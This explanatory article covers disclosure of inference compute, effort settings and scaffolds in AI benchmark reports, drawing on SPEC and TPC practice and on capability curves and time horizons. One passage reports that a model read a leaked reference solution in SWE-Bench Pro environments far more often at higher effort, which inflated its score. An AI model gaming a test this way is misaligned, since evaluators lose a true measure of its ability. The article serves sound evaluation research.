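# Disclosure rules for AI evaluations run at different inference compute settings

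## Background: AI test scores, inference compute and hardware benchmark consortia

AI developers and independent testers measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a model attempts and a program or a judge scores. The score depends on the model, but also on how much computing the tester lets it use while it answers, how many tries it gets and what software surrounds it. Disclosure rules for AI evaluations set out which of these testing conditions a report has to state and in what detail. Makers of processors and database systems faced a similar problem in the 1980s and wrote binding rules for it, some of which may also work for AI evaluations.

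OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much a model's score can depend on the test settings. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% with its reasoning set to "low" and 62.7% at "max", both in a minimal set-up that is the same for every company's models. In a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% on the same games at the "high" setting.

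OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only the 99.9% score in its results table, next to 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Below the table, OpenAI discloses that its scores are the highest at any reasoning setting, and that it changed two settings of the test software for GPT-6 Astra to match real use better. But a reader cannot tell from the 99.9% alone that the run cost about $19,000, that another set-up gives 62.7%, or whether the older model had the same advantages. Both scores are correct, and ARC Prize, which now publishes both with labels, treats them as measuring different things. One compares models through an identical interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the tools its provider built for it.

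### The vocabulary of a test run

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that are often part of a word, and providers charge by the token. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, gives an example of a request with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. The model used 1,024 of the output tokens for reasoning, which the user pays for but never sees, and the other 162 for the answer.

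*Inference compute* is the computing a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computing its developer used to train it. Some authors call it test-time compute. Researchers usually estimate it by counting tokens. By that measure, most of the inference compute in OpenAI's sample went into text that nobody outside the company can read.

An *inference budget* is the limit an evaluation sets on tokens, money, time or attempts per task. OpenAI's interface lets a developer cap output tokens, and a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning may return no answer, which a benchmark will normally score as a failure. In an extreme case from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same model scored 0.08% on a mathematics benchmark with an eight-token limit and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Testers of agents that operate a computer often count steps instead, where each step is one look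 at the screen and one action. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sets limits of 15, 50 or 100 steps.

Benchmarks set their inference budgets in different units, which makes the budgets hard to compare. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to put the usual budgets of several benchmarks on one scale. The limits were set in output tokens, conversational turns and clock time, and for two coding benchmarks the study had to estimate the equivalent in tokens from its own runs.

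A *reasoning effort setting* is a provider's control, with labels such as low, high or max, over how much a model reasons before it answers. *Effort*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the setting as a behavioural signal and not a strict limit on tokens. The labels do not form a common scale, and Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, where Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high, so a tester who compares the two without specifying the setting runs them at different effort levels, perhaps without noticing.

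The *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it has in view) and controls when it stops. ARC Prize and many others call it a harness. The two set-ups for GPT-6 Astra were different scaffolds. Changing the scaffold can change the inference compute even when the model and its effort setting stay the same. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that makes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stop and report any difficulty it meets. In every comparison on two game benchmarks, the agent used more tokens, weighted by cost, with this step than without it.

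A *trajectory* is one complete run of a model on one task, from first prompt to final answer. For a programming task, this might mean reading a bug report, opening some files, editing one, running the tests and submitting the change. The *protocol* is the full set of choices behind a score: budget, scaffold, tools, sampling, attempts, feedback and scoring. Most published scores come with far less detail about the protocol than McFadyen and colleagues gave for TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They ran each model five times per task in each of two conditions, with up to 10 million tokens per trajectory and at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning per model call. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the older part. The model could submit up to 999 times, and in one condition it was told after each submission whether it had succeeded.

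### Three ways to spend more compute

OpenAI made longer reasoning a product with o1, which it announced in September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering. o1's accuracy on AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose steadily when plotted against reasoning time on a logarithmic axis, so each further gain required multiplying the compute.

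A model with tools can also take more steps. Each step is a new call to the model, which has to process the growing task history again, so the cost rises faster than the number of steps. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs and additions to real software. On tasks that the model solved at every effort setting, going from low to xhigh (the highest setting in that comparison) raised the average number of calls per attempt from 14.7 to 28.4 and the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Input tokens, mostly from reprocessing the task history, accounted for $0.43 of the increase.

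The remaining way to use more inference compute is to make more attempts and pick among them. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when limited to the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

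McFadyen and colleagues use "serial scaling" for putting tokens into one long trajectory and "parallel scaling" for dividing them among several shorter ones. In their tests, parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its state, such as a software project. Two evaluations that use the same number of tokens may therefore give the model quite different chances of success.

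In practice these forms of spending mix, and an effort label is a poor guide to the total. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna (a sibling of Sol) solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Switching reasoning off made it 4.58 times as expensive. Running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the common scaffold cost $38,166 at low effort and $26,098 at max.

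Before reasoning models, a tester who wanted to use a lot of compute per answer usually had to build the software to do it. Now the tester can set one parameter in a request, and the provider's default applies if it is left out. Publishers of scores differ in which settings they report. OpenAI reported o1 at its maximal compute setting unless it stated otherwise, and reports GPT-6 Astra at whichever effort level scored highest. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, lists GPT-6 Astra once for each of five effort levels, with composite index scores from 43 at low to 57 at max.

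### SPEC, TPC and MLCommons

The computer industry has been arguing about test settings for about forty years. A handful of workstation makers founded SPEC, now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, in 1988. *SPEC Benchmark*, an entry in the numerical software archive Netlib, lists them as Apollo, HP, MIPS and Sun, but dates the founding to 1989. SPEC now has more than 120 members, including hardware and software vendors, universities, research organisations and government agencies.

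SPEC's best-known product, SPEC CPU, measures how fast a computer does heavy calculation. The 2017 edition has 43 benchmarks, most taken from real applications, including a weather model and a chess program. For each benchmark, SPEC divides a reference machine's time by the tested machine's time. If the reference machine took 1,775 seconds and the tested machine takes about 354, the tested machine scores 5. The headline figure is the geometric mean of the scores across the suite.

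Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, retell the origin of SPEC from a 2021 talk by John Mashey, who helped to create it. The standard test at the time was Dhrystone, a small artificial program. Mashey recalled that it plagued engineers at all the companies, because their marketing departments kept asking for an extra processor instruction to make Dhrystone run well. Such an instruction could raise the score without speeding up customers' own programs. A tech-savvy bar owner in Silicon Valley told the engineers that if they disliked the test, they should give him something better, and they ended up comparing notes in his bar. They found that they all tested their machines with much the same real programs, such as the GCC compiler and the Spice circuit simulator, but with different inputs. They were duplicating each other's work, so they decided to run these tests in a consistent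 way.

This is a founder's anecdote, told more than thirty years later, but the motives in it are believable because they are self-interested. Common rules saved the companies work and gave engineers a reason to refuse tricks. Buyers got a number they could use to choose a machine. When a journalist asked Mashey whether this was foxes guarding the henhouse, he answered, "Nobody is better than a fox at keeping other foxes from eating the hens." Each vendor had the expertise to spot a rival's tricks and a commercial reason to object to them.

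Eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), also in 1988. Vendors had spent several years advertising transaction rates from their own versions of a simulated banking workload, often leaving out the parts that slowed their systems down. The TPC's members sell servers and database software. Its benchmarks measure the performance of a complete database system, for example in orders processed per minute, and the cost of that performance.

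MLCommons is the youngest of these bodies. Companies and university researchers started its MLPerf benchmarks in 2018, when chip makers were quoting machine-learning hardware speeds that nobody could compare, and set up MLCommons in 2020 to run the benchmarks permanently. Its members include chip makers, cloud companies and academics. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a given trained model while meeting a minimum accuracy. MLPerf Inference does not test whether a model gives better answers when it is allowed to compute for longer. Church and Alonso observe that MLCommons has put much of its effort into speed on particular tasks, and less into the quality that users can expect on their own tasks.

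### How far the comparison carries

In SPEC benchmarks, the closest equivalent to an inference setting is a compiler flag. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for a processor, and flags control which optimizations it applies. Two testers with the same machine and source code can get different speeds because they chose different flags. The rules for SPEC CPU 2026 therefore require a published result to describe every condition that affects performance, and they separate "base" results, which use common settings for a whole suite, from "peak" results, which use settings chosen for each program. When Mashey looked up the paper behind the top entry on a language-model leaderboard, it reminded him of a vendor's performance brief from the 1980s, with many benchmarks and comparisons with competitors wherever the writers could find them.

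SPEC benchmarks and AI tests differ in what they measure. SPEC fixes the correct output in advance and accepts a run only if the machine produces it, within a tolerance, so flags can change only how long the work takes. An engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation remarked around 1982 that he could make a program run as fast as anyone liked if it no longer had to give the right answers. In an AI test, the share of right answers is the result, and it depends partly on inference compute. A report that gives the score without the compute is therefore incomplete. AI tests also have no natural stopping point. A SPEC program ends when it has done its work, but a model that is still gaining when the budget runs out has shown only part of what it can do under that protocol, as McFadyen and colleagues point out.

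SPEC also assumes that testers know the machine better than people with only indirect contact with it, and it expects others to be able to obtain the same components and reproduce the speed. AI testers, by contrast, often send prompts to a provider's service that returns text but hides the reasoning, so they have to rely on the provider's count of reasoning tokens. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, an economics term for something whose value the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Models with downloadable weights remove part of this difficulty, since a tester with enough hardware can run them directly. Even then, how a model generates its tokens depends on factors such as numerical precision and the grouping of requests, according to *Inference for Reasoning Models*.

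Disclosure is also limited by how much detail readers will accept. Church and Alonso report that SPEC originally proposed two numbers and that buyers found even two too complicated. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a whole curve showing capability as a function of inference compute. One figure was enough for processor buyers partly because every valid run had produced the same output, which readers of AI scores can't assume.

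## Measuring how the score changes with the inference budget

A capability curve plots a model's score against the inference compute it used. It shows what the model would have scored on a smaller budget and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. Producing the curve often takes no more compute than measuring a single score. The tester gives the model a large budget, records how many tokens it has used each time it submits an answer, and then calculates what the score would have been had the test stopped earlier.

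### Building the curve

McFadyen and colleagues define the curve one trajectory at a time. On a pass-or-fail task, trajectory i gets a final score of 1 if any of its submissions was correct and 0 if none was. For a successful trajectory, κ_i is the number of tokens it had used at its first correct submission. Its own curve, S_i(t), is 0 for every budget t below κ_i and 1 from there on. The curve for the whole benchmark is the average over all N trajectories:

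S(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

S(t) is the share of trajectories that solve their task within t tokens. Suppose a model produces ten trajectories, each capped at 10 million tokens. Six succeed, after 0.3, 0.8, 2, 3, 4 and 7 million tokens, and four fail. Then S(1M) is 20%, S(5M) is 50% and S(10M) is 60%. A tester with a limit of 1 million tokens would have reported 20% for the same model on the same tasks.

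The second formula gives the growth rate at the cap, meaning how fast the score is still rising where the test ends:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, and dividing by log10(2), about 0.301, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. In the example, g is (60 − 50) / 0.301, or about 33 points per tenfold increase. This is the slope over the last doubling and does not predict that 100 million tokens would bring the score to 93%. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

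The result depends on what is counted. Their token count includes everything the tested model reads and writes, including hidden reasoning, but excludes the tokens a grading model uses. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, the research nonprofit METR (2026) would also count costs outside the model, such as the price of running an experiment the agent orders.

A curve of this kind can't fall, because a trajectory keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues credited only the first or only the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. They dropped most on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A user who can't recognise the good answer would probably get the last one, so the report has to state which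 submission earns the credit.

Estimating scores at smaller budgets from one long run also assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. METR doubts that this always holds, since people plan a job differently when they have a day than when they have a week. It adds that nobody knows how large this effect is for agents. Cutting the long run short is reasonable if the model does not know its budget, but if the tester tells the model its budget, which METR thinks is ideal, each budget needs its own runs.

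When a model answers once, without tools, there is no series of submissions to cut off at different budgets. The tester instead has to rerun the whole test at each reasoning effort setting. The resulting curve differs from one made by holding effort fixed and changing the token cap, as McFadyen and colleagues did. The axis of the effort curve should show the tokens the model actually used, because effort labels have no common scale.

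### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The study's main experiment ran six models on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. As in the TerminalBench runs, each model produced five trajectories per task in each of the two feedback conditions. McFadyen and colleagues added two sets of cybersecurity results that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already collected, also with five trajectories per task. One set covers 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, with a cap of 50 million tokens. The other covers The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a cap of 100 million tokens.

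For the five main benchmarks, the study compared the score at its own budget cap with the score at the budget published evaluations usually allow. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
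| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

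TerminalBench is close to FrontierMath in the last column, although its raw gain is small. The raw gain is small because the study's cap is only 1.4 times the usual budget it starts from. TerminalBench limits clock time, and McFadyen and colleagues put the token equivalent between 0.9 and 7.3 million. They measured the gain from the top of that range, which corresponds to a limit of 3.3 hours, although the median task allows 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both figures can be right because they start from different budgets, so a report that gives a gain from extra compute should state the starting and final budgets.

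For FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models is almost as large as the average, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam also depended on feedback. It was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each submission was correct, and 8.3 points when it was not.

These results all come from one simple scaffold, and the study treats them as a minimum for what easily reproduced methods can achieve. FrontierMath contributed only twelve tasks, so a single problem can change its result by several points, and some of its public problems may have been in the newer models' training data. The study used subsets of most benchmarks, so its absolute scores aren't comparable with published ones. The difference between benchmarks is more reliable, because the same models and scaffold produced gains of about 12 points on one test and almost none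 on another.

### When a score is a lower bound

A score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound, and the study found many such scores. g was above 1 for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and for all ten models on the capture-the-flag suite at 50 million. A small cap can hide a model's ability to complete long tasks. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

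A time limit can have the same effect. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write tasks for testing and training other models that are neither too easy nor too hard for a given target model. The agent Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. The longer limit let it run the target model on its drafts, which is the only way to find out how hard they are, and adjust them. The extra time also changed which of the benchmark's three parts the agent was best at.

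The threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase is a convention, and with samples of this size, one or two late successes can move a model across it. A hundred tasks with five trajectories each make 500 trajectories under one feedback condition. Two successes in the second half of the budget add 0.4 points, which gives a g of 1.3 and puts the model above the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 60 trajectories, a single late success gives a g of 5.5. The TerminalBench result is convincing because it is the same for all six models. A claim that one model is above or below the threshold on one benchmark needs an error range, or at least the number of late successes behind it.

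### What a plateau shows

A flat curve shows that using more inference compute in the same way did not improve the score. Several possible causes would produce the same curve, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

A flat score curve may mean that the model stopped making progress before it used its budget. McFadyen and colleagues ended a trajectory early when a grading model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. In the runs without feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench trajectory before it used up its 10 million tokens, and it ended 92% of those on SWE-Bench Pro. HealthBench's flat curve therefore means that models settled on an answer early and repeated it. It doesn't show what they would have done with 10 million tokens of useful work. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of the trajectories without feedback ran out of tokens.

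A score may stop rising because the method of using the compute has reached its limit, even though the model has not. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fifteen hard programming tasks and compared several ways of using the same number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model revised its code after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 78% and the feedback loop solved 93%. At 20,000 tokens, the versions with feedback reached at least 97.8%, while independent attempts had levelled off near 80%. A tester who had tried only independent attempts might have mistaken that plateau for the limit of the model.

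A score may also level off because there is nothing left to gain. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview was completing most of the steps. The score at the plateau is enough to tell these two apart, so a report that says a model "plateaued" should always give that score.

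Broader surveys differ on whether plateaus are normal. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared scores and token use across many published runs. He found diminishing returns in every half-year of releases, with scores levelling off or falling past some number of tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the source of The Last Ones, tested seven models and found no plateau. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since Ruiloba Portilla's data lean heavily on exam-style questions. His trend lines also connect the best models at each level of token use, which are different models at different levels, so a dip at the high end may only mean that the models using the most tokens were not the best ones. To find a particular model's plateau, a tester has to vary that model's budget.

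A rising curve can also be misleading. Some SWE-Bench Pro environments contain the software's later history, including the change that solves the task. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read this reference solution on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%, so part of the apparent gain from more reasoning came from finding the answer. Testers should read some of the trajectories that succeeded only at high budgets before attributing a steep curve to the model's ability.

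### Time horizons

The budget also changes estimates of how fast AI is progressing. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on cybersecurity tasks.

AISI recalculated these horizons for different token budgets, using the same kind of data that produces a capability curve. For a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a success that took more tokens counts as a failure. AISI then fits a curve relating success rate to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. At the current frontier, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about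 4 hours.

Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the small budget. A 60% steeper trend would shorten that to about 2.9 months. AISI concludes that the estimated rate of progress depends partly on the evaluation budget.

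Longer tasks need more tokens, which plausibly explains the direction of this effect. Across AISI's cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose as a power law of the time a human would need, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore takes roughly five to ten times the tokens. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a long horizon.

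The figure of 14 hours is much less certain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, notes that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and few of those six have human timings. It also reports that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The later estimate at 50 million tokens lies beyond the longest task and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. It is good evidence that the small budget understates what the newest models can do, though it only weakly indicates by how much.

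### Comparing generations at matched budgets

If a developer tested last year's model on FrontierMath with 1 million tokens and this year's with 10 million, the larger budget would add about 12 points to the apparent progress, based on the average gain in the table. Using the same budget for both models removes this error, but the result can still depend on which budget is used.

In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models outperformed older ones most clearly at large budgets. They calculated the rank correlation between release date and score at the cap, where 1 means that every newer model beat every older one. It was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag suite, 0.87 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and only 0.07 on HealthBench. These numbers are descriptive because each main benchmark had only six models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest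 models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

The study also examined how newer models improved on older ones. It counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two trajectories solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and solved those tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench. They used fewer output tokens per solution on four of the six. A comparison at one small budget captures the token savings but can miss harder tasks that only the newer model would have solved later in the run. According to AISI, newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which the averages don't show.

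In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, and proposes plotting performance against compute. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* describes GPT-5.5 as more capable than GPT-5.4 and says it uses significantly fewer tokens on the same tasks in Codex. A comparison at the same effort label would therefore give GPT-5.4 more tokens. If the two models tied in such a test, plotting their scores against tokens would show that GPT-5.5 reached the same score with fewer tokens, an improvement that a table of scores would not show. At equal token budgets, GPT-5.5 could use the tokens it saved to attempt more.

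Default settings can distort a comparison between models, because they differ from one model to the next. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents on data analysis and found that, under the provider's defaults, GPT-5.5 reasoned and GPT-5.4 did not. Switching reasoning on gave GPT-5.4 a large gain. Raising GPT-5.5 from its default to high effort changed its accuracy by 4.3 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on another, and the error ranges for both changes included zero. The gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on the setting chosen for GPT-5.4.

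AISI has kept its 2.5-million-token cap for comparisons over time because the cap keeps scores away from 100% and makes old and new models comparable, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what frontier models can do. This is defensible for a trend line if the budget appears next to it. To judge what the newest model can do, it is better to follow McFadyen and colleagues' recommendation and test every generation with the same protocol over the same wide range of budgets. Outsiders often can't apply this recommendation to published scores. Of the 61 sources that the study collected for its seven benchmarks, 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit.

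### Where more compute does not help

Extra reasoning does little for a model that doesn't know the answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to the internet or other sources. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at the top setting as at the bottom, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5% on one benchmark between low and medium effort and nothing more at high. Zhao and colleagues argue from information theory that further reasoning cannot add information about the answer, because it only reprocesses what the trained model already contains. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from the wording of a question about it.

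Longer reasoning made some models more willing to guess. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, wrong answers on one benchmark rose by 25% as reasoning grew more than eightfold. 95% of the new errors were on questions the model had declined to answer at low effort. Correct answers stayed roughly flat, so plotting them alone would not have shown this change. When a model may decline to answer, the tester should plot wrong answers as well as right ones.

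Google's Gemini 2.5 models were an exception in the same study. They gained more than 6% on one benchmark when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because they often could not finish reasoning at the lower limit. Even on a test of pure recall, then, scores can rise steeply at the low end of the budget range, and too small a budget will make a model seem to know less than it does.

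Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to provoke this. In one, they mentioned an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. In a second set-up, the researchers let models choose how long to reason, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. The first result is better evidence that length itself does harm, because the researchers asked for a given amount of reasoning. When models choose the length, one that is already confused may write more.

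Gema and colleagues show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy on tasks designed to bring out this failure. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer. They leave open how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy on the benchmarks people normally report.

Many reports that higher effort hurts agents on ordinary benchmarks rest on small differences. In *Reveree* (2026), a test of reverse engineering, Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. Those scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so the decline may be only one task per step. Sun and colleagues saw GPT-5.6 Sol drop from 76 to 73 of 89 TerminalBench tasks between high and xhigh effort, losing eight tasks and gaining five. They ran each task once per setting, and in a check with repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about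 as often as expected by chance.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train language models, suggests a reason why more reasoning effort can lower a score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did worse at high effort than at medium, and at high effort it used almost twice as many tokens and had to summarise its earlier work more often. But GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high effort. On *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other companies' models did not. Testers therefore can't assume that two models' scores will change with the inference budget in the same way, even on the same benchmark.

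The cumulative curve S(t) cannot show whether extra reasoning lowers the score, because it can never fall. To test for this, evaluators must run the model several times separately at each effort level and score the final answer from each run.

### Choosing budget points when money is short

For agents that submit answers as they work, the cost of measuring the curve depends almost entirely on the highest budget, not the number of points. One run to 10 million tokens gives the scores at 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 million, while separate runs could use up to 18.5 million tokens per task. The money saved is best spent on a higher cap or more trajectories.

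A useful curve needs at least three points. One should be the budget used in earlier reports, so that the new score can be compared with old ones. The other two should be the highest affordable budget and half of it, which together show how fast the score is growing at the cap. With money for five points, a tester can add a low budget typical of everyday use and one point in the widest remaining gap. The points should be spaced by multiples, such as 1, 3 and 10 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Equal steps would therefore crowd the points at the high end, where the score changes least from one to the next.

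Runs with a high token cap often cost less than the cap suggests, because many stop early. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Some settings, such as effort level, need a new set of runs for each point. For these, testing three levels several times each is more useful than testing five levels once each, because chance can easily produce a reversal.

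AISI and Irregular also suggest choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. They expect this figure to fall at first as successes appear, then rise once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that still fail. In the example of ten trajectories above, the cost per success is 4.8 million tokens at a cap of 0.5 million, 4.6 million at 1 million, 7.0 million at 5 million and 9.5 million at 10 million. The rule would pick 1 million tokens, where the score is 20%, over 10 million, where it is 60%. It suits a reader who wants to know what a solved task costs, but a tester measuring how much the model can do should go well past the budget it picks.

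Testers can also save compute by running fewer repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, from August 2026, presents a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials, it cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. Those trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics problems and science questions, and AISI expects smaller savings where few repeats are planned. The tool prompts the tester to collect more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, because a rare success may be the most important result of the test. A tester who cuts repeats by hand should be equally careful with tasks that the model has solved once or never.

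Dropping the longest tasks is a bad economy, since they are the ones that respond most to the budget.

### When one budget is enough

A single score at a stated budget is enough if the curve flattens early and reliably, as METR also concludes. The curve does so for HealthBench in McFadyen and colleagues' protocol, and often for closed-book factual questions once the model has enough tokens to finish its reasoning. The tester still has to show that the curve is flat. A pilot on a few dozen tasks at several times the chosen budget is usually enough to show this, if the sample includes hard tasks and the report gives the pilot's result next to the main score.

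Testing at one budget can also be right when the question fixes the budget. A company that will allow its support agent 50,000 tokens per customer needs the score at 50,000 tokens, and an evaluator extending a long-running trend line needs the score at the budget the trend started with. Neither score measures the most the model can do, and the report should not present either as if it did.

The pilot needs to be repeated for each new generation of models, because a budget that was ample for one may be too small for the next. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown from one half-year of releases to the next. AISI and Irregular reported that extra budget rarely changed the results of cybersecurity tests, but that this appeared to change with the models released in November 2025.

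## Stating which system was tested and how much compute it used

A capability curve describes one particular system, which the model's name alone doesn't fully identify. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a position paper at ICML 2026, starts from two scores on Humanity's Last Exam: 41.4% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Pro is the same model with tools and parallel computing added, but according to the paper, leaderboards list both results as "GPT-5.5". A reader could easily mistake the 15.8-point gap for a difference between two models.

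OpenAI's own results show where the gap comes from:

| System | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 42.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% |

Tools alone added 10.8 points to GPT-5.5's score, and the Pro setting alone added 1.7. The remaining 3.3 points appeared only when OpenAI combined the two. Tools therefore account for most of the gap, and a report that disclosed the extra compute but not the tools would omit the larger cause. Under matched conditions, the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never differed by more than 1.6 points, so a comparison that doesn't match the tools mostly measures their effect rather than the difference between generations.

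OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.5*, describes Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses parallel compute. OpenAI's table gives Pro its own column and tool use its own row, so confusion arises when someone copies a score without those headings. But the table omits how many attempts Pro makes in parallel and how many tokens they use. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk.

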